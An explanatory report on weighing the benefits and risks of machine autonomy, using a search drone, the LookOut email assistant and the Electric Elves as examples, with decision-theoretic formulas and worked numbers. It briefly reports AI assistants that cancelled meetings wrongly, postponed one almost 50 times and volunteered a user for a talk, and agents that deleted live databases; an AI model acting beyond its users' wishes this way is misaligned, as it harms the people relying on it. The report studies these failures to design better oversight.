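# How much autonomy to give a machine: weighing its benefit against its risk, in ordinary use and in emergencies

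## What does it mean to grant a system autonomy?

In engineering and artificial intelligence, autonomy is the extent to which a system selects and carries out actions without a person's approval. Automatic trains, driver-assistance systems, rescue robots and software agents that edit code or send emails all have some autonomy, and a designer, operator or regulator has decided how much. Autonomy can make a system faster and let it work where no person can direct it, but it also removes a chance for someone to catch a mistake.

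Suppose a drone is searching a hillside for a missing walker while its pilot watches the camera feed from a vehicle two kilometres away. The drone passes behind a ridge and the radio link drops. It still has charge and half a valley to search, but nobody can tell it whether to keep searching or fly home.

### Automation, autonomy and ability

The simplest way for a drone to handle a lost link is to follow a rule that somebody wrote before take-off: if the link has been down for ten seconds, climb and return to the launch point. This is automation, the execution of a fixed rule. The drone flies back without help, but the person who wrote the rule made the only real decision. Autonomy begins when the drone compares courses of action, using the wind, the remaining charge, the ground it has not yet covered and perhaps a warm shape on the thermal camera, and picks one.

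Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, draw this line by the complexity of the task. A washing machine and a robot vacuum cleaner both run with little help, but the washing machine goes through a predetermined cycle, while the vacuum cleaner has many possible routes across a room. Their formula for autonomy, α, is

$$\alpha = I\,(1 - e^{-C/\lambda})$$

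where I is independence, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the initiative the system takes; C is task complexity, the number of possible ways to carry out the task; and λ is a benchmark for what counts as complex. A machine that labels bottles with no outside input has I = 1, but its C is so small that its autonomy is close to zero. With full independence and C equal to λ, autonomy comes to 0.63. With C at three times λ it comes to 0.95, and it never reaches 1. As technology advances the benchmark rises, so a machine that stays the same loses autonomy over the years, and the first washing machine would have scored higher in its own day than it would now. The definition of C has a gap, which Beernaert and colleagues acknowledge: it leaves out uncertainty, and uncertainty is most of the drone's trouble.

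Sifakis (2018), writing from computer science in *Autonomous Systems*, draws much the same line. A thermostat is automated but not autonomous, because it has a fixed goal, an explicit controller that switches between two modes, and readings that need no interpretation. His account of planning shows how much more the drone has to do. He models the surroundings as a set of states, linked by moves the agent can make and by changes it can't control. Under a sound plan, no uncontrolled change leads to a bad state, and the agent's own moves can still reach the target. For the drone, turning and climbing are its own moves, gusts are uncontrolled changes, and a crash is the bad state. A computer can work out every sound plan in a small, closed world, but not on a real hillside, where a sound plan may not exist. In practice, the software therefore plans a short way ahead and then plans again.

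Writers disagree on whether autonomy is something a system has or something people give it. Sifakis calls it a capacity, and so do Lassiter and Bent (2026) in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey that finds no standard definition even of the word "agent". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead treats autonomy as a design decision about how far the developer lets the agent run without involving its user. In this sense, a highly capable agent that has to consult its user before every step has little autonomy, while a mediocre one may run unattended on a narrow, simple task. The rest of this report uses this second meaning because it is more useful to anyone deciding what a machine may do. They can quickly change what the machine is permitted to do, but they can't make it more capable just by giving it permission.

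Capability is how well a system can perform a task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, cautions that capability tests often record success under given conditions, whereas what matters in many settings is reliability, meaning success over repeated trials. A drone that once spotted a walker under trees has shown the capability, but whether it would do so on nineteen flights out of twenty bears more directly on what it should be allowed to do alone.

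A system's action space, which is distinct from its autonomy, is everything it can affect through its tools, permissions and physical reach. Fitting the drone with a hook that can drop a medical kit expands its action space, but if the pilot must still confirm each drop, the drone has gained no autonomy over dropping things. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, makes the same distinction for software agents, whose configuration sets their autonomy and whose tools set their action space. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available tools for such agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. The last group rose from 27% to 65% of use over that period. These figures are based on downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever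 called the tool. They still suggest that agents' action space has grown considerably, which would be true even if every agent had to ask permission before acting.

### Three scales, and the drone on each

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. The scale has ten levels, which describe how a person and a computer share a decision. The table paraphrases the levels and applies them to the drone when its signal is fading but not yet lost.

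| Level | Who does what | The drone as its signal fades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides; the computer at most executes | The pilot notices the weak signal and steers for home |
| 2–4 | The computer supplies options and, higher up, a single recommendation; the person decides | The screen offers "return", "climb" and "continue", or recommends one of them |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and executes it if the person approves | The drone proposes to continue and waits for consent |
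| 6 | The computer selects an action and gives the person time to stop it | The drone will continue in ten seconds unless the pilot cancels |
| 7 | The computer acts and always reports | The drone continues and sends a notice |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports if asked | The drone continues and keeps a record that the pilot can request |
| 9 | The computer acts and reports if its program so determines | The drone continues and sends a notice only if the event meets a threshold in its software |
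| 10 | The computer determines both whether to act and whether to report | The pilot has no part in the matter |

At level 5, human approval (often called "human in the loop"), the system may not act until a person consents. At level 6, human supervision (or "human on the loop"), the system acts unless a person stops it. So if nobody responds, the system acts at level 6 but not at level 5.

Behind the ridge, the drone has no link to its pilot. At level 5, it waits for consent that cannot arrive and hovers until the battery forces it down, unless someone gave it a separate rule for that case. At level 6, it waits ten seconds for a veto and then proceeds. Since the pilot cannot send a veto, the drone is in practice at level 7 or above, with its report delayed until the link returns. A system's level of autonomy during a failure can therefore differ substantially from the level in its design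 document.

Another weakness of the scale is that its levels don't all measure the same thing. Up to level 6 they describe what the person may decide, and from level 7 upwards they mostly describe what the person finds out. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

In the same year he co-wrote an alternative, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. On the search drone, gathering is almost wholly automatic, since the camera sweeps and records by itself. Analysis might be partly automated, with software marking warm shapes and the pilot judging which are sheep. Acting is highly automatic even on a drone that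 leaves every decision to its pilot, because software holds it steady in the wind. Only deciding is in dispute when the link drops. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a pilot may stop watching the raw video because the software marks the shapes.

Sifakis divides the work more finely, into perception, keeping an up-to-date model of the surroundings, managing goals, planning, and adapting the system's own behaviour. Either a person or the machine may be in charge of each function, and the level of autonomy is defined by which functions the machine controls. Listing goal management separately is helpful because "find the walker" and "bring the aircraft back" are competing goals, and an agency might reasonably let a drone plan any route while keeping the choice between those goals for itself.

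Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by the role that remains for the user. Their five roles were written for software agents built on language models, but they fit the drone well enough. As an operator, the pilot plans the search and asks the software for help. As a collaborator, the pilot splits the valley with the drone, and either can hand work to the other. As a consultant, the pilot answers questions, such as where walkers usually leave the path, and can request changes, but the drone plans and flies the search. As an approver, the pilot hears from the drone only when the drone is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as dropping the kit. As an observer, the pilot can only read the log and press an emergency off switch.

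When the radio link is down, the pilot cannot even act as an observer, because the off switch also works by radio. The drone then has more autonomy than the highest level on the scale, whatever role its designers intended for the pilot.

Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to find an agent's level, partly so that an outside body could certify it. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then increases the user's involvement each round until the success rate passes a threshold. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's level. The experiment is sensible, but it seems to bring capability back into the measure of autonomy. An agent may need its user in the second round because its design requires it to ask or because it wasn't good enough to finish alone, but it gets the same level either way.

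### Why one number misleads

A single label such as "level 6" may not describe a whole machine, because its autonomy can vary by task. Beernaert and colleagues point out that a self-driving car may have one degree of autonomy for driving and another for parking, so they prefer to say that a system operates autonomously at some task rather than that it is autonomous. For anyone who wants a single figure, they offer a weighted average. Suppose two drones are scored on navigating and dropping supplies, with equal weight for each task. One scores 0.9 for navigating and 0.1 for dropping, and the other scores 0.5 for each, so both average 0.5. A rescue service might still fly the first over a village and refuse to fly the second there, because dropping a crate on a roof is worse than taking an odd route.

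Permission also varies between actions within a task. At Feng and colleagues' approver level, the user lists in advance which actions need consent, such as anything involving a login screen, and the agent does the rest without asking.

A system's autonomy also varies with the situation. The car industry's scale, which Sifakis reproduces, runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (no human intervention), and at level 4 the car drives itself only in limited areas or under special circumstances. A level therefore describes both the car and its operating conditions, the range of situations for which its makers designed and tested it. Some systems change level while they run, a design known as variable autonomy. For example, a drone might need approval for every change of route while its communication link holds, choose its own route once the link has been down for a minute, and return the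 decision to its operator on reconnection. Each handover, in either direction, is a transfer of control.

A realistic permission for the search drone would therefore set out specific actions and conditions rather than a single level of autonomy. After a minute without contact, the drone may continue the search alone if it is daylight, the ground below is uninhabited, and at least 40% of its charge is left. It may not release anything.

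### The terms of the comparison

Whether that line is a good one depends on the possible harms and benefits. Weighing them requires a few terms, illustrated here with invented figures.

Harm is damage to something people value, as when a falling drone injures a hiker. Probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an event is. If two flights in a hundred end in a crash, the probability of a crash is 0.02. Risk combines harm and probability, so a 0.02 chance of losing a €10,000 drone is an average loss of €200 per flight. Expected value averages good outcomes as well as bad ones, weighting each by its probability. If continuing the search finds the walker on five flights in a hundred, the expected benefit is 0.05 walkers found per flight. The expected value is that benefit minus the expected losses, and calculating it requires some way to compare the value of a life with that of a drone.

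Reversibility is how fully and easily an action can be undone. A drone that flies home needlessly uses some time and a battery charge but can go out again, while a crash onto a road is permanent. Software agents can also do irreversible things. Stein cites agents that deleted live databases by mistake, which they could do because they had tools for irreversible actions.

The baseline is what would actually happen if the system were not allowed to act alone. It is the easiest of these terms to get wrong, because people tend to imagine an alert and well-informed human in the machine's place. If the pilot can drive round the ridge and restore the link in two minutes, the drone gains very little by continuing without it. But if the next aircraft cannot fly until morning, letting the drone continue may be well worth the same risk of a crash.

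### Sifakis's statement of the problem

Sifakis puts the designer's question as how to choose the autonomy level "for risk-benefit optimization", and he names four factors that determine the answer.

One is how trustworthy the system must be. He calls a system trustworthy if it behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks and unpredictable events. In 2018 he judged semi-autonomy to be the realistic choice for systems that are both critical and complex, and gave cars with driver assistance as his example.

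The other factors are kinds of complexity. Autonomic complexity is the difficulty of operating without a person, which comes from ambiguous sensor readings, surroundings that the system can only partly observe or control, conflicting goals, plans that are hard to compute, and unforeseen change. A chess-playing robot faces only the difficulties of goals and planning, while a self-driving car faces all of them, as does the drone. Design complexity depends on how intricately each component interacts with its environment and on how the components coordinate, from fixed controllers in a building to a group of robots that reorganises as it moves. Implementation complexity concerns where the system makes its decisions and stores its information. This matters little for a single drone, but ten drones that have lost contact with one another and with the pilot will each have an incomplete record of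 the ground the group has covered, and these records will increasingly differ.

All four factors on the list concern risk, though the question is how to weigh risk against benefit. Required trustworthiness reflects how much a failure would matter, and the three complexities reflect how hard a failure would be to prevent. No factor covers the benefit or the baseline, so a designer who worked through all four would still not know, for example, whether anyone else could reach the walker before dark.

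## How can the benefit of autonomy be weighed against its risk?

Decision theory includes the benefit and the baseline that Sifakis's four factors leave out. Its usual method gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how good or bad it would be. An action's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, and the best action is the one with the highest expected utility. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies this method to software that offers unrequested help. Under its rule, a system should act on its own only if acting has a higher expected utility than doing nothing.

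### Act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Its makers had initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut then chose whether to open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

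The user either wants this help or doesn't. Let B be how much better it is to act than to do nothing when the user wants the help, and let C be how much worse it is when the user doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants it, acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives a threshold of

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Suppose B is 6 and C is 4. LookOut should then act if it is more than 40% sure. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window is more annoying, so C might rise to 9 and the threshold to 60%. If the user is in a hurry, missing the help matters more, so B might rise to 12. With C back at 4, the threshold falls to 25%. The numbers are invented, but Horvitz describes both shifts. The same level of confidence may therefore justify acting for one user but not for another.

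Asking the user is a third option. It usually does less harm than acting when the user doesn't want help, but also less good when the user does. Suppose asking is worth 4 if the user wants help and −1 if not, while acting is still worth 6 or −4. LookOut should then do nothing if the chance that the user wants help is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 60%, and act if it is above 60%.

Horvitz also let users set the thresholds by hand. This avoids the arithmetic, but a threshold still implies a judgement about the outcomes. Someone who lets a machine act only when it calculates at least a 90% chance that the action is wanted is treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. Working out this ratio is a quick way to check whether a rule of thumb is reasonable.

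*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rule from research on deferral, which means handing hard cases to an expert. The machine should defer when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus any loss caused by asking. This rule is better than asking whenever the machine is unsure, because asking an expert who would be just as unsure only adds a delay.

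LookOut's questions caused the user little trouble. If the user ignored one, the animated character on the screen made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Questions cause much more trouble when other people have to wait for the answer.

### The meeting that moved almost fifty times

The Electric Elves were software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each person's assistant, called Friday, could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Its hardest regular decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user could normally answer this more accurately than Friday, but constant questions were a nuisance, and a slow answer kept everyone else waiting.

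Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe their first attempt at the problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Each time a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees (branching sets of rules fitted to data), one to choose the action and one to decide whether to consult the user.

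Early tests went well, but if Friday consulted a user who didn't reply, it waited indefinitely while the user's colleagues wasted their time. The researchers therefore made Friday decide for itself after five minutes without a reply. Performance improved, and they began to run the system around the clock.

It then failed in several ways. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide. Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

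Waiting for a person, acting alone, and the obvious compromise between the two had all failed. Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday needed to take into account how much harm each mistake could do and to plan several steps ahead.

### Adding time to the comparison

The model has four parts. The first is the expected quality of a decision, EQ, which combines the chance of getting it right with the harm of getting it wrong, and can change as information comes in. The second is P(t), the probability that the person replies at each moment after the machine asks. The third is W(t), the harm that has built up if nobody has decided by time t. The fourth is that the machine may be able to gain time, for example by postponing the meeting, though this does some harm of its own.

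A strategy is a planned sequence of these moves. In strategy A, the machine decides at once. In strategy H, it gives the decision to a human and waits for as long as it takes. In strategy H(5)A, it asks, waits up to five minutes, and then decides by itself. Ignoring any purchase of time, the expected utilities of A and H are

$$EU_A = EQ_A(0) - W(0)$$

$$EU_H = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,\big[EQ_H(t) - W(t)\big]\,dt$$

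The second formula takes each moment at which the person might reply, subtracts the harm done by then from the value of the person's decision, and averages over all those moments. For a strategy that stops waiting at time T, the average covers only replies before T. The machine then adds the value of its own late decision, multiplied by the chance that it has to make one:

$$EU_{H(T)A} = \int_0^T P(t)\,\big[EQ_H(t) - W(t)\big]\,dt + \Pr(\text{no reply by } T)\,\big[EQ_A(T) - W(T)\big]$$

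Scerri and colleagues concluded from the model that a machine should take a decision back from a person once the expected harm of waiting longer exceeds the extra quality of the person's decision. If waiting does the same harm every minute, and the person is equally likely to reply in any minute, the case for waiting is as strong after an hour as it was at the start. A machine that was right to ask should then keep waiting, with no time limit.

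Time limits make sense if the harm from waiting grows faster the longer the machine waits, as when a full lecture room is getting restless. They can also make sense because silence is evidence that the person can't be reached. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a person is reachable, and that a reachable person takes five minutes to reply on average, with the same chance of replying in the next minute however long they have already taken. After ten minutes of silence, the chance that the person is reachable has fallen to about 24%. Similarly, when a drone is behind a ridge, each silent minute makes it more likely that the link is down and less likely that the pilot is still thinking.

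The model also explains the failures with the five-minute limit, H(5)A. Users took about five minutes to answer at their workstations, an hour when they had only a handheld device, and two days to decide about giving a talk. H(5)A works well if Friday's decision would be about as good as the user's. But the researchers estimated that the user's decision might be ten times as valuable for an important meeting, and H(5)A does very badly in that case. They found no strategy that suited every case.

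Their final system therefore chose among strategies with a Markov decision process, a planning method that accounts for the possible consequences of a sequence of actions. It made many thousands of decisions over several months, and Scerri and colleagues report that these were consistently sensible. Users could also forbid particular actions or require the system to consult them, regardless of the calculation's result.

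### A worked example

Invented figures make the trade-off easier to see. A drone has filmed warm shapes in two gullies, and its software can send a ground team up one of them. Sending the team up the right gully is worth 10 and sending it up the wrong one costs 20. The software picks correctly 85% of the time. The search coordinator picks correctly 95% of the time but needs ten minutes to study the footage. If waiting costs w per minute, then

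- acting at once is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5
- asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 − 10w = 8.5 − 10w

Asking first and sending the team without asking are equally good at w = 0.3. If each minute of delay does more harm than that, the software should send the team without asking. The table repeats the calculation with a more harmful error and with a coordinator who is sometimes out of contact.

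| Situation | Act at once | Ask, before the cost of waiting | Break-even cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error costs 20 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| An error costs 100 | −6.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| An error costs 20; coordinator reachable 70% of the time | 5.5 | 5.95 | 0.045 |

The last row assumes that if the coordinator can't be reached, the team stays where it is, which is worth 0. Asking is then worth 70% of 8.5, and even a small loss from waiting makes acting better.

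When the coordinator always replies, the break-even point is the difference in accuracy, multiplied by the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision, divided by the length of the delay. Long delays and lost contact therefore favour the machine. High stakes on their own favour the person, but only because the person is more accurate. If the software were right 97% of the time, higher stakes would strengthen the case for letting it decide, even if the coordinator could answer instantly.

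A time limit helps in the last row. If the software asks, waits ten minutes and then decides for itself, the strategy is worth 7.6 before subtracting the loss from waiting, and the break-even point rises from 0.045 to 0.21. With errors at 100, letting the software decide after asking, instead of having it stay put, reduces the strategy's value from 3.15 to 1.2, because the software's own decision has a negative value.

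If staying put really is worth 0, the team should stay put as soon as waiting for advice loses more than 0.45 a minute. The middle row doesn't justify acting whenever waiting loses more than 1.1 a minute, because 1.1 is only the point where acting and asking are equally bad, at −6.5 each. Horvitz's rule compares acting with doing nothing, and his threshold here is 100/110, or 91%, which the software doesn't reach.

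Staying put may not be worth 0, though. If the walker is likely to freeze, staying put might be worth −30, and an action worth −6.5 would be the better choice. So a change in the value of staying put can reverse the decision, even if the software and the harm its mistakes cause stay the same.

### Buying time with a reversible step

The choice so far has been between committing the team and leaving it idle. Suppose both gullies start from the same fork, ten minutes' walk away. The software could then send the team to the fork while the coordinator studies the footage. Assume this means a loss of 1 from wasted effort but no loss from waiting, since the team has to walk there anyway.

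If an error does 20 units of harm and each minute of waiting does 0.5, acting is worth 5.5, asking is worth 3.5, and walking to the fork while asking is worth 7.5. If an error does 100 units of harm and each minute of waiting does 1.5, acting is worth −6.5, asking is worth −10.5, and walking to the fork while asking is worth 3.5. Walking to the fork while asking is more useful in the second case, where a mistake and a delay would both be very harmful.

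Scerri and colleagues call this buying time, and they find it most useful when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. Extra time is unlikely to help if the person will probably never reply, and it isn't needed if they are about to. Each of the almost 50 delays did little harm and could be reversed, but that wasn't true of all of them together. Scerri and colleagues also give each further postponement a larger penalty than the last, which would have stopped these delays.

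In a simpler version, LookOut displayed the relevant week when it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, and let the user do the rest. Software engineers can go further by making the main action reversible. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, propose that agents work on separate branches of the data, which people can discard, and that systems be able to roll back changes. If the ground team could turn round, so that an error cost 5 in total, the break-even cost of waiting would fall to 0.15 a minute.

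### The cost of reviewing thousands of actions

An organisation running software agents rarely decides one case at a time. It needs a policy for what share of actions people should review. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model. Let a be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The average cost per action is

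$$T(a) = c(1 - a) + ha(1 + \beta a)$$

The term β stands for propagation. In one of their examples, a purchasing agent misreads a supplier's web page and places forty bad orders before anyone looks. The fewer actions people review, the further such an error can spread, so harm per action rises with a.

To find the cheapest share, set the slope of T to zero:

$$-c + h + 2\beta h a = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a^* = \frac{c - h}{2\beta h}$$

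The best share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. Without propagation, the organisation should review everything if h is greater than c, and nothing if h is smaller.

Darapaneni and colleagues work out three cases with β = 1.5. When the harm per action is 0.8 times the review cost, the optimal level of autonomy is 0.08, so people review almost everything. For a low-stakes agent, they describe the harm as a third of the review cost and give an optimum of 0.78. Their formula gives 0.67 for a third and 0.78 for 0.3, so they probably rounded 0.3 to a third. When the harm per action exceeds the review cost, the optimum is zero.

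A high-stakes agent therefore gets no autonomy in this model, however useful it is, because letting even one action go unreviewed does more harm than reviewing it would. But the model assumes that review is instant and catches every mistake, so nothing would leak from an open valve while a person decided whether to approve closing it.

Darapaneni and colleagues don't include a cost of waiting, but it is easy to add one. If each reviewed action also costs w in delay, c becomes c + w and the optimum becomes

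$$a^* = \frac{c + w - h}{2\beta h}$$

If c = 1, h = 2 and β = 1.5, then a* is 0 when there is no cost of waiting (w = 0). It becomes positive once w exceeds 1, reaches 0.5 at w = 4, and reaches 1 at w = 7. At w = 4, the cost per action is 5 if either everything or nothing is reviewed, and 4.25 if half is reviewed.

The optimum rises further when reviewers make mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) counts the reviewer's own errors against review. In the gully example, the coordinator makes a third as many errors as the software. If review also leaves a third of the harm, the optimum at w = 4 rises from 0.5 to about 0.61.

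Using one number for all actions can still mislead. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 90 with an expected harm of 0.2 each and 10 with 18.2 each. The average is 2, so if waiting has no cost, the formula gives the agent no autonomy. Applied to each group separately, the formula gives full autonomy for the 90 minor actions and none for the 10 dangerous ones, which lowers the cost from 100 to 55. Darapaneni and colleagues also conclude that organisations should set autonomy by class of action. If reviewers can handle only k cases, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that they should take the k cases where review saves the most.

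The loss from waiting for a person also varies when several machines share that person, because one machine's question can delay another's task. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that lack a piece of information and can search for it, ask a person, or carry on with other parts of the task. Suppose the person is available half the time and two stalled tasks lose 4 units and 1 unit of value for each period of delay. The person should first answer the question from the task that loses 4, which makes the other task wait two extra periods on average and lose 2 more units.

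Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each question separately can always put the questions in the best order. Their proposed method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was within 0.07% of the optimum on average, and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask. They assume that the person's answers are always correct, so these reductions come entirely from better timing.

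Their results are also a reason not to judge an agent by how rarely it asks. An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits, but one with nothing else to do may be right to search the records first.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) finds a related effect for language models that pass queries to experts. The optimal threshold for passing on a query depends on how much time remains and how many queries are already waiting. If a company doubles its agents but keeps the same number of reviewers, the queue lengthens and the calculation supports more autonomy, even though the agents are no more reliable. The company should then ask whether hiring another reviewer would be cheaper.

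### Where the calculation becomes unreliable

All these formulas need probabilities, which may be unknown for a new system. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that no one has estimated their model's parameters in a real deployment. The formulas can still be useful, because it's often easier to tell whether a probability is above a threshold than to estimate it precisely. With errors at 100, the drone's owner needs to know only whether the software is right more than ten times out of eleven. If estimates run from 70% to 85%, the software falls short, and a more precise estimate within that range wouldn't change the decision.

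If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, a limited trial may be worth its risk. Bass and Weber (2024), in *Toward Risk Frameworks for Autonomous Systems*, point out that uncertain risk isn't the same as high risk. They suggest accepting some uncertain risk with reasonable safeguards, collecting data, and then loosening or tightening those safeguards. If there is too little data even for that, they would compare the new operation with risks that people already accept. This approach seems right for small drones, where a failure does little harm, but it is a poor way to learn about a failure that nobody could recover from.

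Rare catastrophes are harder to weigh because testing may not reveal them. Suppose the software's decisions are worth 5.5 on average, as in the example, but each also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident with a loss of 100,000. That risk lowers the average by 10, to -4.5, which makes the system a bad idea. Yet a trial of 1,000 decisions would have about a 90% chance of passing without an accident. Even after 10,000 decisions without one, an accident rate of 3 in 10,000 would still be statistically plausible. Ang and colleagues describe the same imbalance in software agents, whose benefits build up gradually over many successes while their failures are abrupt and hard to reverse.

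Using many copies of one system creates another risk, which is that they all fail together. If 100 machines each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, one fails per day on average, and there is almost no chance that all of them fail at once. If they instead share a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing each day and disabling them all, the average is still one failure per day, but all 100 fail on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The expected harm is the same in both cases if each failure does the same harm regardless of the others. But if total harm grows with the square of the number of failures, because rescuers and spare parts run out, the expected daily harm is about 2 times that of a single failure in the independent case and 100 times in the shared one.

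Shared flaws also weaken automatic checking. If a machine is wrong 15% of the time and an independent checker misses 15% of its errors, about 2% of decisions are wrong and get through. If the checker tends to miss the same errors the machine makes, the figure could be close to 15%. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) lists this as an open question for software engineering, where one agent often reviews another's work. Until someone measures the correlation between the machine's errors and the checker's, multiplying the two error rates is likely to underestimate how many errors get through.

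Finally, an expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. When the drone crosses a village, the walker gets the benefit and the villagers bear most of the risk. An organisation may also leave out harm that falls on outsiders. Suppose it loses 0.3 from each unreviewed action and strangers lose 1.7. With a review cost of 1 and β = 1.5, counting only the organisation's own loss justifies an autonomy of 0.78, while counting the full harm of 2 justifies none. Conversely, if a delay would harm the public but not the organisation, the organisation will review too much.

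Even when the total includes everyone's harm, that harm may be distributed unfairly. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest a welfare measure with separate weights for overall efficiency, the position of the worst-off, and what people are able to do. They argue that evaluations already contain such weights, and that all the weight usually goes to efficiency because nobody chose otherwise. Setting the weights openly is an improvement, but the formula can't determine what they should be.

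### Expected value or caution?

These problems lead some people to prefer rules that don't depend on probabilities. A worst-case rule picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A precautionary rule forbids an action that might cause serious and irreversible harm until whoever wants to take it provides good evidence that it won't.

Expected value has the advantage of counting the harm of waiting and the harm of acting on the same scale. Over many separate decisions with limited losses, following it should also give the best total result. It includes both the dangers a technology introduces and the dangers it removes, such as the danger to people sent to inspect a damaged bridge. Bass and Weber complain that standard risk analysis neglects the second kind.

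Worst-case reasoning is most persuasive when one loss would end everything. Suppose an action gains a little 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise destroys the organisation. An organisation that takes it 1,000 times has a 37% chance of surviving. An expected-value calculation can account for this if it counts the loss of all the benefits that would have followed, but it requires good estimates of both the loss and its probability, which people are least likely to have. Ang and colleagues observe that people who evaluate automation concentrate on the worst case, and conclude that engineers should limit the damage rather than only improve average reliability.

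The worst-case rule is weak because it ignores probabilities even when people know them well. If staying put is worth 0, the rule keeps the ground team at its base even if the software is right 9,999 times out of 10,000. If the walker may die whether or not the team moves, the worst outcomes are equally bad, so the rule gives no guidance.

The value of keeping options open is a better argument for precaution than simple fear of the worst. An irreversible action removes the chance to learn more and choose again, and a hurried calculation may leave out that loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a practical rule that irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, always need approval, while reversible ones generally don't. Following this rule doesn't require estimating a probability. But inaction can be irreversible too, as when a drone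 waiting for consent hovers until its battery dies.

Several writers combine the approaches by first ruling some actions out and then maximising expected value among those that remain. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues against treating a lack of authorisation as just another disadvantage to be weighed, because a large enough benefit could then outweigh it. Bhati's formula subtracts money, expected failure losses and human attention from the value of a piece of work, but applies only within mandatory security and policy limits. Darapaneni and colleagues do the same with legal limits and note that the organisation gives up some benefit by obeying each one.

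A precautionary limit is easiest to defend if the harm would be irreversible, the probabilities are largely unknown, and there is a safe alternative with few drawbacks. The previous section's rule that the search drone may not release anything meets all three conditions on an ordinary day. A falling medical kit can't be called back, few operators have good figures for drops near people, and the drone can circle over the walker until a team arrives. If the walker is bleeding and the nearest team is six hours away, circling is no longer safe, and someone has to compare the risk of dropping the kit with the risk of waiting.

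## Where does the uncertainty come from?

Whoever decides whether to drop the kit faces uncertainty about the environment, the user and the system's learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. A gust could carry the kit into the walker, and the camera may have missed a second person under the trees. The pilot's last instruction before the link failed, "stay with him", may or may not allow the drone to fly low enough for a drop. The software that marks a flat rock as a safe target may have learned from pictures of summer meadows.

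### What the machine can't see or foresee

Some surroundings are much easier to observe and predict than others. Sifakis compares a chess-playing robot, which reads still pictures of a board, with a football-playing robot, which has to work out the positions of moving players from video in real time. Autonomous driving is harder than either, because vehicles and obstacles enter and leave the car's surroundings unpredictably, and traffic rules are difficult to state formally.

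One measure of partial observation is the detection rate, the chance that a sensor picks up something that is there. Suppose the walker is equally likely to be in either of two gullies. If the camera's detection rate is 70%, flying over one gully and seeing nothing lowers the chance that he is there from 50% to 23%. If trees reduce the rate to 20%, the same flight lowers it only to 44%. A drone set to assume 70% when the true rate is 20% will stop searching the right gully too soon. A rescue team can check the rate by hiding dummies for the drone to find, though the result holds only for similar ground.

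Some uncertainty comes from chance, such as the timing of the next gust, and remains however much anyone learns. The rest comes from ignorance. Engineers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more information would reduce it. Suppose a drone has failed on 30 of 1,000 flights in ordinary wind, a rate of 3%. Nobody has flown it in volcanic gas, but an engineer guesses 3% there too, and trusts that guess about as much as a record of one failure in 33 flights. A failure on the next flight would raise the estimate to 3.1% for ordinary wind, or to 5.9% for gas.

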